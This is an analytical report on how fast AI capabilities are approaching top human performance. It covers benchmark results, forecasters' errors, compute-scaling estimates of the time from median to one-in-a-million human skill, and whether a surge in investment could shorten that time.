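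Mathematics took a little longer. GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, an exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States. In September 2024, o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each problem and 93% when it chose from 1,000 attempts. OpenAI says the higher score would place it among the top 500 students in the country. The gold-medal-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which draws the best school students in the world, followed in July 2025, 14 months after GPT-4o's release.

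By the end of 2025, AI had also outscored teams of outstanding mathematics undergraduates and specialists on FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics. The teams, about 40 people in all, had together solved 35% of a set of its problems in four and a half hours with internet access, while the best model was at 40% by the end of the year. The teams had little time for problems this hard, so their score underestimates what experts can do.

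### Work that professionals judge

Unlike contest problems, most professional work doesn't have short, checkable answers. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (September 2025) introduced GDPval, a benchmark of professional work. Professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, wrote its 1,320 tasks based on real work products, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other experts then compared a model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which.

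OpenAI's models had won roughly 10% of these comparisons a year earlier and about 35% by the launch, according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*. The best model at the launch was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which won or drew 47% of the time, while GPT-5 did so 38.8% of the time (CoinGeek). By December the leading figure had risen to 70.9%, for GPT-5.2 (Arora, 2025, *GDPVAL*). The most recent published win rates, from April 2026, are 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 (Mint's *ChatGPT GPT-5.5 vs Claude Opus 4.7 vs Gemini 3.1 Pro*).

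The best models therefore caught up with experienced professionals between September and December 2025. Their win rate took about 15 months to rise from one in ten to seven in ten, though the later figures include draws and the earlier one may not.

Under the Elo formula, a score of 38.8% corresponds to a rating 79 points below the opponent's, and a score of 84.9% to a rating 300 points above it. By this measure, OpenAI's models gained about 380 points in eight and a half months, slightly more than the 355-point gap between the median active grandmaster and Magnus Carlsen. Both scores count draws as wins, which overstates them, so the true gain may differ.

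A win rate of 84.9% against typical professionals doesn't show that a model matches the best ones. We would also need to know how often the best professionals beat typical ones on the same tasks. The graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time on a sample of the tasks, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, so even an outstanding lawyer would lose some comparisons because of a grader's taste.

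OpenAI now uses an internal successor to GDPval, called GDPval v2, with longer assignments. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that in November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on GDPval v2 than its predecessor. This gain doesn't show how either model compares with people.

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, MIT researchers Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked workers to judge how a manager in their own job would rate a model's answer to a typical text-based task. Their fitted curves, which pool more than 40 models, imply that on a task that takes a person four hours, about 59% of answers are good enough to use without edits, about 48% are at least average for the job, and 25% are superior.

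We can use these figures to estimate roughly how long models will take to move from average to superior work. The odds of an average-or-better answer are about 0.91 and the odds of a superior one are about 0.33, a ratio of 2.75. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the rate of usable answers on tasks of three to four hours rose from 50% to 65%, so the odds grew about 1.6-fold a year. If the odds of superior answers grow at the same pace, in about two years models will give superior answers as often as they now give average-or-better ones. That is much slower than the contest results suggest. "Superior" here means better than the average worker in the same job, which is well short of the best.

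### If models match experts, why do experts still have jobs?

A reader of the first human-tier study objected that its claims can't be true in any plain sense, because average people, skilled generalists and domain experts are all still employable. In this reader's view, the tier names are misleading, and the lab showed only that AI can do more complex tasks over time, which was already clear from other measurements.

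The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab agreed that reaching the domain-expert level on a benchmark doesn't mean a model can replace domain experts. Real work involves ambiguity, social context and long stretches of revision, which benchmarks are designed to leave out. But the lab defended the comparison because real experts had taken these tests, with limited time, and had scored lower than the leading models. It planned to add more complex benchmarks and further kinds of difficulty to show where models are still behind.

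The objection is right about the names, since "domain expert" suggests someone who can do an expert's whole job, and the scores cover only the part that can be tested with questions that have known answers. Employment is a poor test of the claim, though, because firms need time to adopt a tool even after it is good enough. OpenAI points out that the internet and smartphones took more than a decade to go from invention to widespread use.

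Tests that include more of the job support the objection better. GDPval's prompts supply everything the model needs, whereas people at work spend much of their time finding it. In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis published GDPx, which gives models up to eight hours for each task in a simulated workplace. One finance task involves searching about 2,000 files on a company takeover. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12% of the tasks. *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026), on the Turkish site Tamindir, reports that every model scored zero in law and only one scored above zero in finance.

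So models can beat professionals in most comparisons on GDPval and still fail most GDPx tasks. Safety filters caused some of the GDPx failures by blocking models from working on cybersecurity and biology tasks. We also can't place 12% within the human range unless professionals try the same tasks under the same time limit. For example, a senior lawyer might complete nearly all the legal tasks in eight hours, or only half of them.

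### What forecasters expected

Most forecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it has. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared about 18 months of forecasts, including his own from a panel he joined in August 2025, with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less.

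| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (programming) | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

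Todd's forecasts on the two benchmarks were higher than most people's, so the typical error was larger than his. The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although mathematicians could take several years to validate the proof. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

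Mostly only the leaders of AI companies expected too much progress, and they were only modestly wrong. Todd estimates that advances they predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months. *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers considered extreme, was also fairly accurate, with events moving at 70% to 90% of the speed it described.

Todd gives two reasons for his forecasting errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, but he wasn't sure this would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores. On an S-shaped curve like the lab's, going from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, because each roughly doubles the odds of a correct answer. If a forecaster sees a rise from 2% to 4% and expects another two points next year, the forecast will be far too low.

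These forecasts are one writer's selection, and forecasts of benchmark scores may be unusually easy to beat because AI companies compete on benchmarks. Forecasters did much better on the wider economy, where most of them, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

Past forecasting errors are a weaker reason to bring forward the lab's projection of October 2027 for top performers than they would be for a more cautious forecast. Many of the forecasts that proved too late, including Todd's, allowed for a return to the slower trend from before 2024, while the lab extended the recent trend. The lab's date could also move by several months in either direction because of the two 90% scores that define top performers.

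## How much more computing separates average from top human level?

To take AI from the level of a median person to that of a one-in-a-million person, developers would have to multiply effective compute by about 40 on one estimate and by more than 50,000 on another. Effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as larger training runs, has been growing roughly fifteenfold a year. At that pace, the smaller increase would take a little over a year and the larger one about four years.

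### Equal gains for ten times the computation

Both estimates rely on how test scores rise with training computation. Epoch AI compared models' scores on GPQA Diamond, the test of difficult science questions, with the computation used to train them. Below 10^24 operations, most models did no better than guessing. Above that, scores rose about 12 percentage points with every tenfold increase. On the hardest problems in the MATH set, the gain was about 17 points, though scores varied more around that trend. So a developer who gains 12 points on GPQA Diamond by going from 10^24 to 10^25 operations has to go to 10^26 to gain the next 12.

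A model's test loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* describes a power law in which accuracy, defined as one divided by the loss, grows as the 1/20th power of computation. Ten times the computation therefore cuts the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss would take 2^20, or about a million, times the computation. Three tenfold increases in a row bring the loss to 89%, 79% and 71% of its starting value. These steps are nearly equal, so a power law with such a small exponent looks much like a logarithm over this range. *Scaling laws vs individual differences* (2022) adds that even very simple toy models follow power laws of this kind, for reasons that remain unclear.

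*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fits an S-shaped curve to test scores, which rise in equal steps only in the middle of the curve. An older projection by CSET, a Georgetown University policy research centre, illustrates the flat upper end. Raising the computing budget for a code-writing model from $10 million to $100 million lifted its pass rate from about 65% to 75%, but CSET expected only 80% for $1 billion and 90% for $1 trillion. Record pass rates had already beaten those figures because users had found better ways to apply existing models.

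Better methods have also pushed GPQA scores above the trend. At 12 points per tenfold increase in computing, going from guessing (25%) to the 69.7% scored by the specialists OpenAI recruited would take 3.7 tenfold increases, or about 5 × 10^27 operations. That is ten times the computing used in the largest training run Epoch AI lists, that of xAI's Grok 4. Yet o1 passed those specialists in 2024, and the best score has since reached 94.6%, according to *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026).

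Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 38% on GPQA Diamond. Three months later, Llama 3.1 scored 45% at the same size and with about the same computation. A larger Llama 3.1, with nearly five times the computation, scored 51%. Three months of better training raised the score about as much as the extra computation did, although each score has a margin of error of three or four points.

### Greenblatt's exchange rate

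To estimate the crossing time, we need to know how far more computing moves a model up the human ranking. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a tenfold increase in effective compute lets a developer run three times as many copies of a model, make each copy 1.25 times as fast, and improve its rank among human professionals twentyfold. A model as good as the 1,000th best software engineer would then become as good as the 50th best.

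Greenblatt limits the rank rule to roughly the top quarter of people. He also offers an alternative, in which each tenfold increase in computing adds about 1.2 SD of skill instead of improving the rank twentyfold, though he describes his view as "maybe a bit above 1 SD with huge error bars". The table applies both rules to a profession of 2 million people. It starts from the median, which is below the range the rank rule is meant to cover.

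| Tenfold increases | Rank, improving twentyfold each time | The same rank in SD above the median | Rank, gaining 1.2 SD each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 50,000 | 2.0 | 230,000 |
| 2 | 2,500 | 3.0 | 16,000 |
| 3 | 125 | 3.8 | 320 |
| 4 | 6 | 4.5 | 2 |

After four tenfold increases in computing, the model reaches nearly the same level under both rules, but the last part of its progress is slower under the rank rule. Greenblatt expects the rank rule to be more accurate near the top of the human range, because AI has historically crossed that range more slowly than the SD rule would predict. For AI above the level of the best humans, he prefers the SD rule.

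His evidence for about 1 SD per tenfold increase in effective compute comes from two successive OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. He puts GPT-4 at 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5. GPT-4 scored higher by 0.5 SD on the SAT (a US college admissions test), 1.2 SD on the law school admissions test, 1.9 SD on a calculus exam, and 1.0 and 1.4 SD on two parts of the graduate school admissions test. The average gain is 1.2 SD, or 0.8 to 1.2 SD per tenfold increase.

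He then compared o1-preview, o1 and o3 in Codeforces programming contests and on the AIME mathematics exam, and judged each model about 1 SD better than the one before. OpenAI had said that o3 used ten times as much computation as o1, and he thinks the increase from o1-preview to o1 was similar. The Codeforces percentiles OpenAI published imply a gain of 0.9 SD from o1-preview to o1 and 1.65 SD from o1 to o3, so he may have understated the second gain.

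A reader objected that these tenfold steps counted only practice by reinforcement learning and left out the earlier training on text. Suppose o3 used as much computation for practice as for text. Then o1 used a tenth as much for practice as o3, and o1-preview a hundredth, so total computation only doubled from o1-preview to o3. A gain of 2 SD from a doubling would be nearly 7 SD per tenfold increase. The reply was that o1 had far too little practice for this kind of task, so more was bound to help a lot, and that increasing both stages in the best proportion would have given a gain near 1 SD per tenfold increase. Practice may also have been an easy place to find gains, in which case later increases will bring less.

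Greenblatt meant his rates for a time when AI systems already do all AI research, and for gains that come from better algorithms. He thinks the return at today's level is probably substantially lower. Applying his rates to current AI progress may therefore overstate its speed.

### A higher rate from IQ tests

Another forum writer estimated a return about three times Greenblatt's by comparing AI benchmarks with IQ tests. A person's chance of answering a typical IQ question correctly rises from 10% to 90% over about 50 IQ points. AI models go from 10% to 90% on a typical benchmark with about a tenfold increase in effective compute. If the two curves are equivalent, a tenfold increase adds about 50 IQ points. Nearly everyone falls within a range of 90 points, or 6 SD, which would correspond to about two tenfold increases. The writer thinks a tenfold increase could add anywhere from 25 to 100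 points.

The assumption that the curves are equivalent is the weak point. Benchmark designers don't publish tests that models already pass, and they mix easy and hard questions so that a test stays useful for longer. The width of the AI curve therefore depends partly on their choices, and might be about the same if AI were improving half as fast.

Direct measurements give a lower return on compute. On IQ questions kept off the internet, the best models rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 by the middle of 2026, or 15 to 20 points a year. Effective compute grew at least tenfold a year, so a tenfold increase brought at most about 20 points, or 1.3 SD, which is close to Greenblatt's figure. The writer treats it as a lower bound, because some kinds of question are much harder for models than for people, and this holds down the models' overall score even while they improve quickly.

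This may well be right about the underlying rate. But a model has to handle the parts of a job it does worst before it can match an outstanding person at the whole job, so the slower figure seems more useful for estimating a crossing time. A virology test also suggests a slower rate. GPT-4 Turbo was at the 43rd percentile of human experts in mid-2023 and o3 was at the 94th in April 2025, a gain of about 0.9 SD a year.

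### From computation to years

A one-in-a-million person is 4.75 standard deviations (SD) above the median. If each tenfold increase in effective compute raises AI capability by 1 SD, going from the median to that level takes 4.75 tenfold increases, or about 56,000 times the effective compute. If each tenfold increase adds 3 SD, it takes 1.58 of them, or about 38 times the effective compute.

Two growth rates turn these distances into years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the computation used to train leading language models has grown 5x a year since 2020. For algorithms, a common figure is 3x a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) arrives at 3x from what it costs to run models, after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. Together they give

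5 × 3 = 15x a year, or log₁₀ 15 = 1.18 tenfold increases a year

4.75 ÷ 1.18 = 4.0 years, and 1.58 ÷ 1.18 = 1.3 years

The latest data still support the figure for training computation, but newer estimates for algorithms are mostly higher. Ho and colleagues found 6x a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of 2x to 6x. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's best guess is 10x when practice and better data are included, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2x and 50x.

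| Training computation, per year | Algorithms, per year | Effective compute, per year | Years at 1 SD per tenfold increase | Years at 3 SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5x | 3x | 15x | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| 5x | 6x | 30x | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| 5x | 10x | 50x | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| 3.6x | 3x | 11x | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| 2.5x | 3x | 7.5x | 5.4 | 1.8 |

Because the calculation uses logarithms, doubling the rate of algorithmic progress from 3x to 6x shortens the time from average to top human level by only a fifth. How much skill improves with more computing matters much more, since the two estimates of it differ threefold.

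Some published rates of algorithmic progress are far higher than those in the table. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly the computation needed to match an existing level of performance falls. A developer who is catching up can train a small model on the output of a stronger one. That reduces the computation needed for existing abilities but doesn't give the leading developer a more capable model, so 60× is too high a rate for estimating when AI will first match the best people.

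### Will training computation keep growing fivefold?

The last two rows of the table show what happens if training computation grows more slowly. Part of its past growth came from training runs getting longer, by about 1.4x a year. Epoch AI argues in *Longest training run* that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, and expects developers to reach that limit around 2027. Without longer runs, growth of 5x a year would fall to about 3.6x, unless developers add chips faster.

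The 2.5x in the last row is the yearly growth in the computing power of newly sold AI chips. Leading companies' computing power can grow faster than the chip supply while their share of that supply is rising, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* predicts that this will become harder within a few years. How long they can keep trying also depends on how much they can spend.

The trend is also less smooth than it looks when summarized as a single number. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training computation for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it focused on further training of a smaller model.

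Slower growth in computation could slow algorithmic progress too. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older design it replaced. The transformer was about 6 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. At 2023 levels of computation, switching to the transformer accounted for 72% of the efficiency gains the study measured, on a logarithmic scale. Some of the efficiency gains that researchers measure from year to year may therefore come from using a few old inventions at larger scale.

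These experiments were small, and the study extrapolated their findings over several further tenfold increases. If the result holds, though, the two growth rates in the calculation aren't independent. If growth in training computation fell to 2.5x a year and algorithmic progress fell with it to 2x, the crossing would take 6.8 years at 1 SD per tenfold increase and 2.3 years at 3 SD.

### One bell curve and one skill

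The calculation assumes that skill follows a normal distribution, which puts a one-in-a-million performer 4.75 SD above the median. Among FIDE-rated chess players, the best was about 0.6 SD further above the median than a normal distribution predicts. At 1 SD per tenfold increase in computing, the extra 0.6 SD would add about half a year.

The assumption that AI improves at a single skill matters more. In Greenblatt's exam data, the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 raised scores by 0.5 SD on one test and 1.9 SD on another. If that step was worth 1.25 tenfold increases, the middle of his range, and each rate continued, AI would take about ten years to cross 4.75 SD on the slow test and under three on the fast one. Both estimates are weak because they rest on one pair of models, but the average of four years can hide wide differences between skills.

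Returns to computation must also stay constant over the whole range, and recent history gives some reason to doubt this. On Epoch's capabilities index, the best score has risen 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, while models that don't reason before answering have gained only 6 points a year. Training computation grew about 5x a year throughout. A new way of using computation more than doubled the pace of improvement, and a forecaster who measured returns before September 2024 would have missed this change.

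The index also allows a check that doesn't involve SD. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab placed average humans and top performers 3.98 points apart on its own scale, which is about 74 points on Epoch's. Models would cover that distance in 5.3 years at 14 points a year, or in about 12 years at 6 points a year. If effective compute grows 15x a year, it would increase tenfold about six times in 5.3 years, somewhat more than the 4.75 from Greenblatt's rate and nearly four times the rival figure. The lab's estimate of the distance is rough, but the index, the IQ questions and the virology test all suggest that the crossing would take about four to five years rather than one.

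### Imitating people and practising against a checker

Returns to more computing seem most likely to change near the top of the human range, because models get much of their knowledge from predicting text that people wrote. Suppose that 1 in 100 people who write about a hard problem get it right, and the rest make the same mistake. With no other information about the writer, a model minimises its prediction error by giving the right answer 1% of the time. More computation brings the model closer to that 1% rate rather than to always being right.

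Developers can improve on this by selecting expert writing, and a model can combine the knowledge of thousands of specialists. But almost no text shows how to do a task better than the best person at it. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model*, an earlier forecasting tool, measured text-trained models by how hard their writing was to tell apart from a human expert's. A model with a perfect score would write only as well as the expert.

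The supply of good text also limits scaling. Developers usually use extra computation to increase model size and training data by about the same factor. Four years of fivefold annual growth would multiply computation by 625 and require about 25 times as much data, while the amount of writing by one-in-a-million people would stay nearly fixed.

Training on problems with checkable answers doesn't have this ceiling. If a program can verify a proof or run code, developers can reward a correct answer even if no person has found it. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts can learn from that success, and more computation allows more attempts. The reward works the same way after the model passes the best human, which fits AlphaGo Zero's steady rise through human level at Go.

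This works only where checking is easy and reliable, as it is in mathematics and much of programming. In geology or urban planning, someone may have to run an experiment or wait years to learn whether an answer was good, and more computation does little to shorten the wait. A constant return up to the one-in-a-million level is therefore most plausible in fields where answers can be checked automatically. In other fields, models may quickly reach the level of a good professional by learning from professionals' written work, then improve more slowly than the calculation predicts.

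## Could a surge of money and researchers close the gap quickly?

The estimate of about four years from average to top human level assumes that AI research keeps growing at its recent pace. A surge of money and researchers could shorten that time, but less than proportionally. In the standard economic model of research, with a fairly generous assumption about how well researchers can share the work, ten times the effort cuts a five-year transition to about 1.6 years. A tenfold surge would also be very hard to arrange now, because four US companies expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on data centres, chips and other equipment in 2026, which is nearly all the cash their businesses generate.

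### The argument, premise by premise

The case for a surge has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI that works as well as an ordinary person is worth far more than AI that falls short of that.
2. The prize draws in much more money and talent.
3. More effort makes AI improve faster.
4. AI therefore crosses the upper half of the human range much faster than the lower half.

Tom Davidson built a forecast around a loop of this kind for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* describe the loop as "Better AI → automates more tasks → more economic impact → more investment → better AI". Takeoff speed here means how quickly AI, or its effect on the world, grows as it approaches and passes human level. The Open Philanthropy report measures it as the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted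 by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them.

In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson assumes that capability rises continuously with training computation and better algorithms, so his investment loop needs no sudden breakthrough. Much of the later acceleration he describes comes from AI doing the research, as *Davidson on takeoff speeds* explains, but the investment loop would work even if people did all the research.

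Yudkowsky has described a more abrupt version. In a 2021 discussion with Christiano, he imagined an exciting result that leads to "a boardroom decision to go all in and invest $100M on scaling the AI". A slightly weaker system might not have produced that result, so the money would arrive late and all at once. (The four companies now spend $100 million in a little over an hour.)

The value of AI might rise steeply as it nears human level. Suppose a person charges $100 for a task, and checking an AI's attempt costs $40. If the AI succeeds half the time, checking every attempt and paying a person to redo the failures costs $90 on average, which saves $10. At 90% success, the saving is $50. Once the AI is reliable enough that nobody needs to check its work, the customer saves nearly the whole $100. The last improvements are worth the most, but AI already saves money when it is well below human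 reliability, so investors have a reason to fund it early.

The money and researchers have already come. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up capital spending (spending on long-lived equipment and buildings) at Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That was 84% of what they spent in all of 2024, which implies about $250 billion for that year. Tom's Hardware gives a total of $410 billion for 2025. Their spending has nearly tripled in the two years to 2026, while models were climbing from average to expert scores on many tests.

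### What ten times the effort buys

Economists often describe research with an equation of this form:

dA/dt = c × R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of the technology, such as the efficiency of AI algorithms, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much researchers lose by working in parallel. Twice as many researchers achieve twice as much if λ is 1, but only 1.41 times as much if λ is 0.5, because some repeat each other's experiments or wait for each other's results. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, constant effort improves the technology by the same percentage every year, and if β is positive, that percentage falls as the technology improves. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the same equation to estimate how far AI could speed up technology in general.

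To get the crossing time, hold effort constant and collect the terms in A on one side:

A^(β−1) dA = c × R^λ dt

Adding up both sides from the starting level A₀ to the finishing level A₁ gives the time T:

T = (A₁^β − A₀^β) / (β × c × R^λ)

Effort appears only as R^λ in the denominator, so the crossing time is proportional to R^(−λ). The starting and finishing levels affect the crossing time but not the proportion by which extra effort shortens it. If λ is 0.5, ten times the effort multiplies the time by 10^(−0.5), or about 0.316, so a five-year crossing would take about 1.6 years. The table gives the crossing time in years for other values.

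| Effort compared with today | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 times | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 times | 2.8 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| 100 times | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

An exponent of 0.5 is on the optimistic side of published estimates. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists estimates from studies of the United States, Germany and other rich countries. Most fall between 0.1 and 0.5, though one study's range reaches 0.85. A pooled analysis by Sequeira and Neves, described in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), also found fairly strong diminishing returns to research inputs. Many of these studies measure output in patents, so they are only a rough guide to AI research. With an exponent of 0.25, the crossing would still take almost three years even with ten times the effort.

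The exponent may also fall as a field grows. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers the possibility that a growing research workforce takes on the most easily divided tasks first, so extra people do less to speed up the tasks that remain. One extreme version replaces the power law with a logarithm, making the technology's growth rate proportional to ln(S), where S is the number of researchers. Going from 1,000 researchers to 10,000 then raises ln(S) from 6.9 to 9.2. This speeds up progress by only a third, so a five-year crossing from average to expert level would take 3.75 years.

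These calculations compare a surge with constant effort, but effort is already growing fast. If it grew 77% a year and λ were 0.5, a crossing that takes five years at constant effort would take 3.1 years. An overnight tenfold surge would then save about 1.5 years, rather than the 3.4 years in the table. The earlier four-year estimate also includes rapid growth in computing, so spending shortens that estimate only if spending grows faster than the trend.

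### Why the upper half can take longer

More effort speeds up progress across the whole range from average to expert human level. The conclusion of the surge argument, that the upper half of that range will go faster than the lower half, also requires the gain from extra effort to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

A tenfold improvement in algorithms can be split into two steps, each multiplying efficiency by √10, or about 3.16. If skill rises by a fixed amount whenever effective compute is multiplied by a given factor, both steps add the same amount of skill. When β is 1, the term A^(1−β) equals 1, so constant effort adds the same absolute amount to A every year. The first step raises A by 2.16, from 1 to 3.16, and the second raises it by 6.84, from 3.16 to 10, so the second step takes about three times as long.

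Suppose investors now multiply effort by ten at the halfway point. With λ at 0.5, research goes 3.16 times as fast, which exactly cancels the extra difficulty. The second half takes as long as the first, after a surge that would cost trillions of dollars. Crossing it in a third of the time would require a hundredfold increase in effort. More generally, if effort is multiplied by m at the midpoint,

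time for second half ÷ time for first half = 10^(β/2) / m^λ

With β at 0, the same tenfold surge would cut the second half to about a third of the first. The argument therefore depends heavily on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The best-known evidence comes from the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They define research productivity as the growth a field achieves divided by the number of researchers it employs. Their most famous case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Chip companies kept the growth rate roughly constant only by hiring more researchers, and by the 2010s it took more than 18 times as many as in the early 1970s.

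Ideas for improving chips got harder to find, but slowly compared with the progress the field was making. An 18-fold increase in effort didn't raise the pace at all, which is less discouraging for a surge when set against how much chips improved. Doubling every two years for four decades multiplies density by about a million, or six factors of ten. Each tenfold improvement therefore raised the effort needed to keep the same pace by only about 60% on average.

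The model gives a way to put numbers on this. If a technology improves at a steady percentage rate while effort grows, R^λ must be growing in step with A^β. It follows that

β / λ = doubling time of the technology ÷ doubling time of effort

*Estimating Idea Production* describes the same method in terms of growth rates. The table applies it to chips, the US economy and AI algorithms, with λ set to 0.5. The last two columns show how long the second half of a tenfold improvement takes, as a multiple of the first half.

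| Technology | Technology doubles every | Effort doubles every | β | Second half, constant effort | Second half, after a tenfold surge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 2 years | 9.6 years | 0.10 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| AI algorithms, if effort grows like capital spending | 8 months | 15 months | 0.26 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| AI algorithms, if effort grows like training computation | 8 months | 5 months | 0.73 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
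| US economy | about 47 years | about 16 years | 1.4 | 5.1 | 1.6 |

For AI algorithms, the table uses a threefold improvement each year and growth in research effort of either 77% a year, based on capital spending, or fivefold a year, based on training computation. Neither measures research effort directly, because capital spending pays mostly for machines that serve customers, and training computation leaves out researchers. For the US economy, the table uses the 4.3% annual growth in research effort from 1930 to 2015 that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites, and an assumed productivity growth of about 1.5% a year.

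On these figures, AI is somewhere between chips and the wider economy, and a tenfold surge halfway through a tenfold improvement in algorithms would make the second half shorter than the first. However, the full climb from average to top human level is longer. At 1 SD of skill per tenfold increase in effective compute, it would take about a hundredfold improvement in algorithms, with larger training runs supplying the rest, and extra difficulty builds up over that distance. At constant effort, the second half of the climb would take 1.8 times as long as the first with the lower value of β, and over five times as long with the higher one. A tenfold surge at the midpoint would cut these ratios to about 0.6 and 1.7, so the second half might be faster or slower than the first.

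Economists disagree about how to interpret the evidence. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) lists three objections: ideas may have become cheaper to produce, the measurements may be flawed, or discoveries may have become less disruptive without research becoming less efficient. *Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* (2022) cites a critique by Alexey Guzey, who argues that total factor productivity, the usual measure of how efficiently an economy turns labour and capital into output, should never be used to measure innovation. His objection affects the figure for the whole economy but not the count for chips, where the output is a physical quantity.

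AI's recent record suggests that extra effort has mostly sustained progress rather than sped it up. Capital spending nearly tripled between 2024 and 2026, yet the best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen at a fairly steady pace since September 2024. In the model, progress stays steady when greater effort roughly offsets the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. The evidence isn't conclusive, because data centres take time to build and some of the recent spending has yet to produce an AI model.

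### How much room is left?

A surge needs resources that AI doesn't already use. After their first-quarter results, the four companies planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than in 2025. By October, the planned total was $720 billion to $740 billion, according to Fitzgerald. Meta had raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion, and Microsoft had cut $5 billion from its plan because suppliers were delivering capacity late.

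Ten times that spending would be about $7.3 trillion a year, roughly as much as the US federal government spends on everything. At the existing growth rate of 77% a year, spending would reach that level in about four years, so if the trend could last that long, it would produce much of the effect expected from a surge.

Forecasts for 2027 point to slower growth. The Moody's figures in the table come from Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027*, and the Bank of America figure comes from LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. The TrendForce figures come from Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*, and the Gartner figures come from Business Standard's *AI infrastructure spending set to jump 53% to $2.4 trn in 2027*.

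| Forecaster | What it covers | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzgerald | Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | $720–740 billion | About $1 trillion |
| Moody's | Those four, Oracle and CoreWeave | Over $800 billion | Over $1 trillion |
| Bank of America | Large cloud companies | – | Up to $1.16 trillion |
| TrendForce | Nine US and Chinese cloud companies | $957 billion | Over $1.5 trillion |
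| Gartner | AI infrastructure worldwide | $1.56 trillion | $2.4 trillion |

TrendForce expects spending to grow 60% in 2027, down from 106% in 2026. At 60% a year, a tenfold increase would take about five years. At the roughly 37% implied by Fitzgerald's figures, it would take more than seven years. A tenfold increase would bring spending by four companies to $7.3 trillion, three times what Gartner expects the whole world to spend on AI infrastructure in 2027.

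The four companies now spend nearly all the cash their operations bring in, so further growth in spending has to be funded increasingly by lenders and shareholders. In the first nine months of 2026, they spent $496.7 billion on property and equipment and took in $498 billion in cash from their operations, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. A year earlier, they had $144 billion left over after such spending. Google and Meta have stopped buying back their own shares, on which they spent more than $66 billion in the first nine months of 2025. LaC News24 reports that five large US technology companies issued $218 billion of bonds in nine months, and Bank of America expects the large cloud companies to spend about $163 billion more than they take in during 2027.

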